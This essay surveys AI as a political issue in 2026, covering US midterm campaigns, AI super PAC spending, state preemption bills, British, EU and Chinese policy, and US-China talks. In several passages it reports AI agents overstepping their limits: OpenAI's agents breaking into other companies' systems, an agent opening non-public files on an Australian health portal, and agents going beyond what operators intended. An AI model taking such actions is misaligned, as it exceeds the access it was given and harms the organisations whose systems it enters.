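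In *Issue Evolution* (1989), the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson described how sorting happens. Party leaders first take distinct sides, and voters then notice the difference. Over many years, loyalties shift as some people change parties and new voters choose theirs partly by the issue. Their main case was race. In the 1950s each party contained supporters and opponents of civil rights laws. In 1964 a Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson, signed the Civil Rights Act, and the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, a senator who had voted against it. Voters came to see the parties as opposites on race, and party loyalties shifted to match.

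Carmines and Stimson thought few issues get that far. Those that do are usually "easy" issues, which are more about ends than means and which people can answer from gut feeling. One example is whether to allow a data center down the road. Washington has spent much of its time on a hard issue, whether federal reporting rules for AI developers should replace state ones. De Garis's question of whether to build machines that would surpass us would be an easy issue if candidates put it to voters, but few did in 2026.

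### Where the leaders stand

The Trump administration has opposed strict AI laws while endorsing voluntary safety measures. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported.

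Other Republicans have gone further than he wants. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative who used to work in sales at Google, wrote a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won 69.5% of the vote. Many things decide a state primary, but opposing the White House on AI didn't prevent him from winning.

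Democrats campaigned against the industry well beyond Ohio and Texas. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a POLITICO election report by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes winning candidates in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who also campaigned on voters' unease about data centers. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, wants the new majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology executives a large number of subpoenas.

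Extinction came up less often, though Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia raised it in his victory speech. He accused "tech titans" of building bunkers for themselves while they warned that their creations might end humanity. Even listeners who don't believe the warning can take this as an attack on rich men.

The Democrats are less united when they have to legislate. In May, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a replacement for his state's AI law. The privacy group EPIC says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders in Washington have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. In Los Angeles, Guardrails Alliance, a group that favors strict regulation, spent more than $1 million against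 the Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez, who lost to another Democrat.

The first of Carmines and Stimson's steps is therefore only partly complete. The president and the Democrats' loudest critics of the industry are far apart, but each party contains people whose views on AI are closer to the other side's. Some of them have joined the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members and is chaired by two Democrats and one Republican. Its members plan to investigate AI malfunctions and help write laws.

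### The fight over state laws

Federal preemption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group.

The group's president, Matt Schruers, wants a single national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a December 2026 debate, he cited laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. He also argued that conflicting rules hurt small firms most. Fiefia, on the same panel, replied that states act because Congress hasn't. He opposed even a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

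The parties haven't divided neatly over these arguments. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists the vote among several defeats for the industry. A vote that lopsided couldn't happen on an issue that had already divided the parties, though final votes can exaggerate agreement because senators who see that they have lost often join the winners.

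Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft in June 2026 that would override state laws for three years, and that one safety group considered it too weak. The following month they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers who use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It would stop states from adding duties on those developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents.

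Sixteen days after the election, Trahan published an outline of a different bill. It would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal rules do, and would override only weaker ones. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new AI with little human involvement, the process that Good thought could lead to an intelligence explosion. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by December 1, and POLITICO reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

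A split between the two would be the clearest sign so far of party leaders dividing over a measure on loss of control. But Democrats can't pass the bill alone, because they will have 56 senators and most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. Trump can also veto whatever passes.

We also can't infer what people think about superintelligence from their views on preemption. Someone who fears it might support preemption because they prefer one strong national law to fifty weak ones, or oppose it because they trust California more than Congress. Fiefia would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

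### What voters have noticed

Voters can choose a party based on an issue only if they see a difference between the parties on it, and many don't see one on AI in general. In the Associated Press election survey, neither party had a clear lead on AI, and large shares of voters trusted neither party on it.

Democrats do better on AI data centers. A Hart Research exit poll published by the advocacy group Climate Power gave them a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The sponsor wanted a result like this, and battleground voters aren't the whole country. But the contrast makes sense, because Trump had loudly championed data centers while many Democrats ran against them, so voters could see a clear difference.

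In the networks' exit poll, the 23% of voters who called AI and data centers crucial backed Democrats 66 to 31. About 15% of all voters therefore called the issue crucial and voted Democratic, and about 7% called it crucial and voted Republican. The Republican votes are hard to reconcile with the idea that the parties are dividing over AI, and the Democratic votes are only weak evidence for it, since many of those voters would have voted Democratic anyway.

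Most Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans oppose having a data center nearby. In the August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans didn't want one in their community. If the issue had divided the parties, we would expect most Democrats on one side and most Republicans on the other.

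### A division, or a swing that AI joined?

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and flipped six governorships. They gained ground even in states where hardly anyone expected a Democrat to win, including Kansas and South Carolina. Such a broad victory suggests a national cause. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) cites exit polls in which 62% of voters disapproved of Trump, but only 43% had a favorable view of the Democrats. Many people seem to have voted against the party in power without liking the Democrats.

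A candidate's party seems to have mattered more to voters than the donors' views on AI. The best available comparison is between candidates backed by two rival camps of AI donors, one favoring light regulation and the other stricter rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by either camp lost in a Fortune tally of the closest races. In Alabama, the camp for stricter rules spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary, but he then lost to a Democrat in a district redrawn to favor Republicans. In Florida, the camp for lighter rules supported the Democratic congressman Jared Moskowitz, who kept a hotly contested seat.

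This looks like a national swing in which AI was only one issue. Opposition to data centers gave Democrats a concrete way to talk about prices, technology companies and Trump, and it may have won them votes in some places. A change in party loyalties, the last of Carmines and Stimson's steps, usually takes years, and one election with angry voters isn't enough to show that it has happened.

Republicans may also close the gap before it becomes entrenched. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told POLITICO that the party's appeal to "beat China" in AI "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. With opinion this lopsided, the party has little electoral reason to keep an unpopular position unless its president or donors insist on it.

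### The money

The donors had been preparing for this election since the summer of 2025. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides stricter state laws. Its main committee reported to the Federal Election Commission that it raised $50.3 million between August and December 2025. Four people gave nearly all of it: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

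Public First, a rival network, wants stricter safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so neither is trying to make AI a one-party issue. Both also support some guardrails, such as protections for children online, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office.

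Published totals vary because they cover different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| $37.3 million | Leading the Future's reported spending for or against federal candidates | Citation Needed |
| Over $63 million | Public First's spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
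| $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

The two largest network totals come from a syndicated report in NDTV Profit. The smaller figure for Leading the Future is more reliable because Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker run by the writer Molly White, adds up payments that the committees reported. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* supports it, giving $27.4 million for the primaries, and WIRED estimated about $10 million for the general election. Federal filings leave out general advertising about AI and spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million the network spent on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect.

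Public First's own total of $63 million is harder to check. If all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on congressional races, and Leading the Future spent about $37 million of that, the others spent about $42 million combined. Public First's total must then include other kinds of spending.

Neither network was the election's biggest spender. Elon Musk alone put in more than $445 million, and the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million.

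### Why 41 out of 48 isn't impressive

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85%) had won when NDTV Profit published the count, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) won. These win rates do not establish that voters preferred Leading the Future's candidates.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that AI and crypto committees spent mostly in safe seats, which can make their overall win rates misleading. A committee that backs 41 candidates who can't lose and seven in close races can advertise 41 wins out of 48 even if all seven lose. By the morning after the election, news organizations had called twelve competitive races in which the AI and crypto committees had spent money, and the side they backed had lost nine. These figures combine the two industries, and crypto money dominated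 the most expensive race, so they don't show how the AI committees did on their own.

The success rate of AI and crypto donors is also lower when measured in dollars instead of candidates. White's *Election results* reports that these donors got what they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. But only 72% of the money went to the winning side, because they lost some of the races they spent the most on.

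A candidate for a safe seat isn't always sure to win, though. Where one party always wins in November, the primary effectively decides who gets the seat, and Sledge found that most of the two networks' primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt. Donors may also want influence in Congress. A grateful member will probably take their calls, and blocking a law is easier than passing one.

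Some candidates helped by Leading the Future still called for limits on AI. Donalds accepted the help of the group's ads and then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat among its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids".

Some of the advertising can't have taught voters much about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a commercial by Leading the Future's Republican arm that promoted Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". The commercial never explicitly mentioned AI. Messages like this may elect sympathetic politicians, but they don't help voters notice where the parties differ on AI, which is the second of Carmines and Stimson's steps.

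### Four contests

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, sponsored the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. When he ran in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him. Reports put Public First's spending for him at $15 million, but Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies about $13 million. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts spending by three AI-focused committees supporting him at nearly $19 million. Bores finished a close second in the June primary.

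The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result didn't show that voters opposed regulation. Before the vote, White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior congressman would matter little and that the committees mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. The effort lost them donor support. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to the super PAC, said he wouldn't give again. By October, according to Stan, Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

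Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind one of the country's most sweeping AI laws, won a House seat in San Francisco. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him. His victory puts an expert on AI law in Congress, but it doesn't show whether AI moves voters between parties, because no Republican had a realistic chance of winning the seat.

Manny Rutinel is a better test. He helped write Colorado's AI law, made it central to his campaign, and unseated Republican congressman Gabe Evans in a competitive district. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans. Another super PAC, funded by a crypto billionaire but concerned mainly with AI regulation, had spent $977,000 on Rutinel in the primary. His record didn't stop him from winning, but it's unclear whether it helped, because Democrats without such a record won harder seats on the same night.

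Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and also promised phone-free schools and protections for children online. White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money for Graham the day after the election, POLITICO reported $4.8 million, and the Citation Needed tally later reached $5.2 million. The last figure covers two committees. One of them, which the network formed late in the campaign to support candidates who favor data centers, spent $2.51 million, all on Graham, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*.

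Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, concluded from her defeat that "being pro-data center can't help you," though he has an interest in that reading. The network spent heavily as the seat began to look endangered, so the spending may have been a response to her troubles rather than their cause. But it failed to show that the industry can protect its friends, if that was its purpose.

### De Garis's steps and what has happened

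In his 2008 outline, de Garis expected products to get smarter every year and the debate about them to spread from specialists to the public. The debate has spread, but without the breakthroughs in neuroscience that came first in his outline. In his 2001 draft, he also predicted that politicians would avoid the subject as science fiction until they saw that it had become popular. A senator talking about human extinction on election night fits that prediction well.

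De Garis expected parties to form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions. As of 2026, none of any size has formed in the United States, though people with Terran views could sign a statement against superintelligence. The existing organizations are two donor networks, a few campaign groups and a bipartisan caucus, and they disagree mainly about how to regulate an industry that nearly all of them expect to continue. NDTV Profit calls both donor networks "unabashed promoters of AI". Neither network wants humanity replaced, which de Garis's Cosmists would accept, or the most advanced machines banned everywhere, which his Terrans want.

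De Garis's fourth step is panic, in which assassins kill the heads of AI companies and saboteurs attack factories. No assassin has killed the head of a leading AI company, but there have been threats. In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after an apparent threat from a man once associated with a protest group. A threat from one person is serious for its targets, but de Garis forecast a conflict between organized camps. Most of the organized anger in 2026 went into petitions and elections, and people who can stop a data center by voting have less reason to attack it.

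## Is AI becoming a central issue in other countries and between states?

De Garis's forecast was about world politics, so American elections can test only part of it. In 2001 he predicted that rivalry between the United States and China would prevent a ban on dangerous AI.

### Worried countries and hopeful ones

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or excited about AI. A median of 34% were mainly concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. IT-Online reports that about half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The shares who were mainly concerned were lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%), according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

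Concern about AI was low in South Korea, but people who were mainly excited about it weren't the largest group in any of the 25 countries, so the typical South Korean probably had mixed feelings.

The polling company Ipsos asks in separate questions whether products and services that use AI make people nervous or excited. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, 62% of Britons were nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and only 29% were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* describes the same pattern in the United States, Canada and Australia.

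Southeast Asia is among the regions most optimistic about AI. In the 2025 edition of the survey, more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore also said AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). Ipsos has also found strong optimism in China, though its respondents there and in several other Asian countries are more urban and better educated than the general population.

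This fits poorly with de Garis's expectation that people would become alarmed once they saw how powerful the machines were becoming, since people can expect AI to change everything and still look forward to it. But Malaysians who predict profound change may be thinking of their jobs or phones, and might feel differently about a machine that surpassed them at everything.

Income explains little of the difference between countries in how worried people are about AI. Brazilians are as worried as people in the United States, Italy and Australia, though Brazil is much poorer, and South Koreans are fairly calm though their country is rich. Having a national AI industry doesn't explain the difference either. The United States has the largest one, and Americans are among the most worried. South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI systems need, and its people are the least worried.

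Trust in government may matter more. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that most Indians trust their country to regulate AI effectively and few Greeks do, which fits their different levels of concern. Expectations about the economy also seem to matter. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* links excitement about AI to economic outlook, and in 2026 Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse. That explanation is nearly circular, though, because people who expect to gain from something are usually pleased about it, and it doesn't explain why Americans expect AI to hurt their economy.

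### AI's place among national issues

Few international surveys measure how people rank AI against other problems. Public First, a British research firm, not the American donor network of the same name, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that when people looked five years ahead, slightly more than one in three counted the development of AI among their biggest worries. That put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between states.

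British answers look very different when the question is about the present. Ipsos' *Issues Index* (2026) asked 1,003 adults in early July to name the most important issues facing the country. Immigration led with 43%, then the economy with 30%, and healthcare and inflation with 22% each. AI wasn't among the eleven most common answers, ending with unemployment, education and crime at 11% each. Yet in April, 41% of people in the United Kingdom said they were afraid of AI, according to King's College London's *AI and the future of work*.

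The two surveys are consistent, because someone can think that immigration is a serious problem now and that AI will be one by 2031. If Public First's respondents are right about their own future concerns, AI should rise in the British index over the next few years.

Ipsos finished its July interviews about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, so the Ipsos index can't show whether the news raised AI's rank. In October, the cost of living was still the issue Britons reported most commonly, according to the Office for National Statistics.

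### Britain's government changes its mind

Britain last held a general election in July 2024 and Australia in May 2025, and the European Union last elected its Parliament in June 2024, all before OpenAI's disclosure. China doesn't hold competitive elections. For now, government actions are better evidence than votes of whether AI is becoming a central issue in these places.

In a statement to Parliament on September 7, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI described agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had reported such cases. The minister did not announce a general AI bill, but Parliament's human rights committee called for one a week later.

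Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that over 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and the government said a ban wasn't the right approach. The group makes up about one in twenty members of the two houses. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

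On November 30, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" because AI might soon build better AI without human involvement. He said the AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Britain will make controlling AI the main goal of its year leading the G20, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027.

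10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and that the latest Budget included £500 million for testing advanced models, for cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

Burnham's announcement is unusually clear evidence that concern about losing control of AI, and not only about jobs or fraud, can change a government's program. Voters don't seem to have demanded the change. Burnham's office credits his conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. A cyberattack had disrupted Britain's welfare department the week before, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools.

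The bill he promised to pass is narrower than his warning. It covers cybersecurity and would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would help if a criminal used AI to attack a power company, but it wouldn't stop a company from training a system that nobody could control.

A Commons committee on business and science had already asked for powers to do that. It wants a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause high-risk training and block a model's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. At present, the institute can test a model only if the developer cooperates. The committee presents safety as good for business. It calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and it says Britain could sell its testing expertise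 abroad.

No British party has built a new identity around AI. Sobel belongs to the same party as the ministers who turned him down, and a committee that promises both safety and growth is treating AI as a valence issue, one on which parties share the same goals. AI may become more divisive if a regulator ever tries to stop a British laboratory from training a model.

### The European Union, Australia and China

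The European Union passed the most comprehensive AI law long before the incidents of 2026. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, which suggests the main parties weren't divided over it. The law bans a few uses and places duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants. Developers of the most capable models must also manage systemic risks, and the official code of practice lists loss of control as one of four such risks.

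In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EU had given companies more time by postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. European governments probably didn't consider these duties urgent, but the delay is limited evidence of how they view AI risk, because the duties mostly concern discrimination, safety in ordinary products and people's legal rights.

The Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This led to a parliamentary inquiry into how the agent had opened files that weren't public. De Garis expected incidents to turn a debate among specialists into a political one, and this one did reach politicians, though it was minor compared with the poisonings and runaway weapons he imagined. Australians were already among the most worried people in Pew's survey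 before the incident, so the inquiry probably didn't create their concern.

China's leaders don't need to win competitive elections, so AI can become a priority there without public demand. President Xi Jinping talks about loss of control more readily than Donald Trump. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi repeated at their next meeting that AI must remain "under human control", according to China's official news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

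It is hard to know how much this means. A country that is behind in AI has a reason to favor rules that would slow the leader, whether or not it fears the technology. China could show it is sincere by accepting a limit that slows its own companies, or by letting foreigners inspect them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments first discussed AI's dangers at a high level in California in 2023. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when officials met again in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thought China saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. In November 2024, the two sides nonetheless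 agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest at first. Officials told the newspaper that this changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. They saw it chiefly as an unprecedented cyberweapon, a danger that comes from people using AI as much as from AI escaping their control.

In September, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for telling each other about dangerous incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name could easily mislead, because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has renamed the whole technology "super intelligence", which now covers chatbots as well as machines far more intelligent than humans. Counts of how often politicians mention superintelligence will therefore be inflated. *U.S. And China Vow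 Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the agreement, and the Chinese one says "AI". The White House nevertheless claimed that both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The channel deals with a real problem. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, China would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such a break-in wasn't deliberate.

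Making the channel work will take several more steps. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. If a company hid an accident from its own government, the other government would not be warned either. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and employ technical staff to handle the warnings. Each would also want to keep details of its most advanced systems secret.

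Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even under a written promise, a commander with two minutes to decide may approve whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned of this kind of reliance on machines in wartime.

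### The contest over chips

The two governments put far more effort into competing over AI than into controlling it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. China threatened countermeasures, and the rule took effect on the day the two presidents met.

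AI in general already does fairly well on the test of whether states threaten each other and bargain over it. It also affects relations with third countries, since Malaysia's access to chips now depends partly on whether the US government trusts it to keep Chinese customers out.

AI is still one of several disputes. In Shenzhen, Trump also talked about farm exports, Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chips didn't come up in his opening remarks to Xi or in China's official account of the meeting. The leaders may have discussed them in private, or avoided them because a quarrel would have spoiled a friendly visit.

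The competition is also about who leads in AI, which isn't the dispute de Garis foresaw. Both governments want the most capable AI they can get, and Washington limits China's access to chips so that American companies can build more powerful systems first. Bessent described the American lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. In Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), he said the two countries should cooperate on risks while competing for supremacy.

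De Garis expected this rivalry, but only as the obstacle to a ban. In a dispute between states over whether to build superintelligence at all, by contrast, one government would demand that another stop building it because it endangered everyone, and would have to stop too for the demand to be believable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers even an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

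### The United Nations and the countries in between

Most countries can't build the most advanced AI, but they would suffer if someone else lost control of it, so they have more to gain from international rules than the two leaders, the United States and China. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue among governments on AI, but neither can order a company or a state to stop anything. The Security Council, which can issue binding orders, heard warnings from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in September 2026, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

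Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he calls "almost completely good". His opposition will make Burnham's compact difficult to negotiate, because an agreement on human control would achieve little without the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The United States also spends far less on testing, with its equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute receiving about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press.

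Burnham, Xi and Bessent have all said that humans must stay in control. This suggests that loss of control is a valence issue between states as well as within them, meaning that governments share the goal and disagree mainly about what control requires and who should give up what to secure it. Burnham's four proposed guardrails include one that no government would oppose, that "AI does what we want", and they leave those questions open.

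Most of the politicians who ask whether anyone should build superintelligence are legislators without the power to decide. After Meta's chief AI officer warned in November that people might lose control of a superintelligence, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She and Sobel's supporters in London hold something close to the Terran position, at least until someone can show that building such a machine is safe. No comparable group of legislators in either country openly argues for letting machines replace humans.

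## What do earlier issues suggest about whether AI will dominate politics?

Politicians talked about losing control of AI far more in the second half of 2026 than they had before. Other issues have risen as quickly, and political scientists have two well-known explanations of what usually happens next.

### Why attention fades

By 1972 pollution had become a leading American concern within a few years, and the economist Anthony Downs asked how long that would last. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public attention to most domestic problems follows a cycle that has more to do with growing boredom than with changes in the problem. He called it the issue-attention cycle and described five stages:

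1. Some experts and interest groups worry about a problem, but the public takes little notice.
2. Something dramatic happens. People become alarmed, and also confident that society can soon solve the problem.
3. They learn what a solution would cost. Often the problem comes from something that benefits millions of them, as smog comes from cars.
4. Some people get discouraged, others avoid a subject that frightens them, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually competing for their attention.
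5. The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals. But agencies and programs that the government created during the alarm usually survive.

AI risk was in the first stage for decades, starting with Norbert Wiener's warning in 1960. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks like the start of the second, except that few people seem confident of a solution. In the Los Angeles Times story, Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The third stage may have begun too, since voters now hear that slowing AI down would help China, and many of them use chatbots they might not want to give up. Downs would expect interest to decline over the next few years, with some testing institutes and reporting laws remaining.

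Anthony Downs didn't think every problem goes through the issue-attention cycle. Those that do tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, so most people have no daily reminder of them. They also come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and they aren't exciting, or no longer are. AI in 2026 fits the first two descriptions fairly well, since few people live near a data center, and investors and users benefit from AI. It is less likely to become dull, because companies keep releasing systems that do new things.

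Extinction fits the theory awkwardly because it would hurt everyone but hasn't yet hurt anyone. Mass unemployment would fall outside the theory. If AI took the jobs of a third of all workers, the theory would give no reason to expect people to get bored with the issue. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), which reprints much of Downs's article, notes that economic conditions are a constant concern in Gallup's most-important-problem polls, while other issues come and go.

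### Why policy changes suddenly

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain why government policy on a subject can stay almost the same for decades and then change within a year or two. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call the explanation punctuated equilibrium. It starts from the fact that Congress and the president can deal with only a few subjects at a time and leave the rest to groups of specialists. Baumgartner and Jones call a group controlled by a single interest a policy monopoly.

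A policy monopoly lasts as long as outsiders accept a simple, favorable image of what the specialists are doing. Americans once associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical skill, and its supporters made policy with little interference. Opponents then got people to associate it with danger and environmental damage, and the monopoly began to collapse. Newcomers who want change can also choose where to push for it, such as in the states or the courts if Congress won't act.

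Once a subject reaches the national agenda, attention to it can generate more attention. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of Americans calling it the country's most important problem rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then stopped moving together, and specialists took over the issue again.

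AI policy in 2026 looks like a monopoly under attack. The old image of AI as progress and a way to beat China now competes with one of soulless buildings, rich men and machines that don't obey. Opponents who got nowhere in Washington went to state legislatures and town ballots. Politicians also began to copy one another. According to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), at least 22 elected leaders answered Jacob Coxon's post with calls for legislation within 24 hours of his resignation from Anthropic in September.

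Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests there will be a burst of lawmaking, followed by a long period in which a changed group of specialists runs AI policy with little public attention. The theory doesn't predict when the burst will come, and they warn that getting onto the national agenda doesn't guarantee major change, because reformers often lose when decisions are made. Neither their theory nor Downs's gives much reason to expect AI to remain the public's top concern for decades. If it does, the reason will probably have to be something more durable than alarm, such as parties, unions or rival states.

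### Nuclear weapons

In the 1950s and early 1960s, war or relations with the Soviet Union often topped Gallup's polls on the most important problem facing the United States. These answers are hard to interpret, because someone who said "the threat of war" might have been worried about nuclear weapons, communism or her son being drafted. People seldom voted on the basis of nuclear weapons alone.

The closest parallel to the data center votes of 2026 came in November 1982. Nine states held votes on whether the United States and the Soviet Union should freeze their nuclear arsenals, and the freeze won in eight. Two years later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, carried 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Millions of people must have supported the freeze but voted for Reagan because other things mattered more to them.

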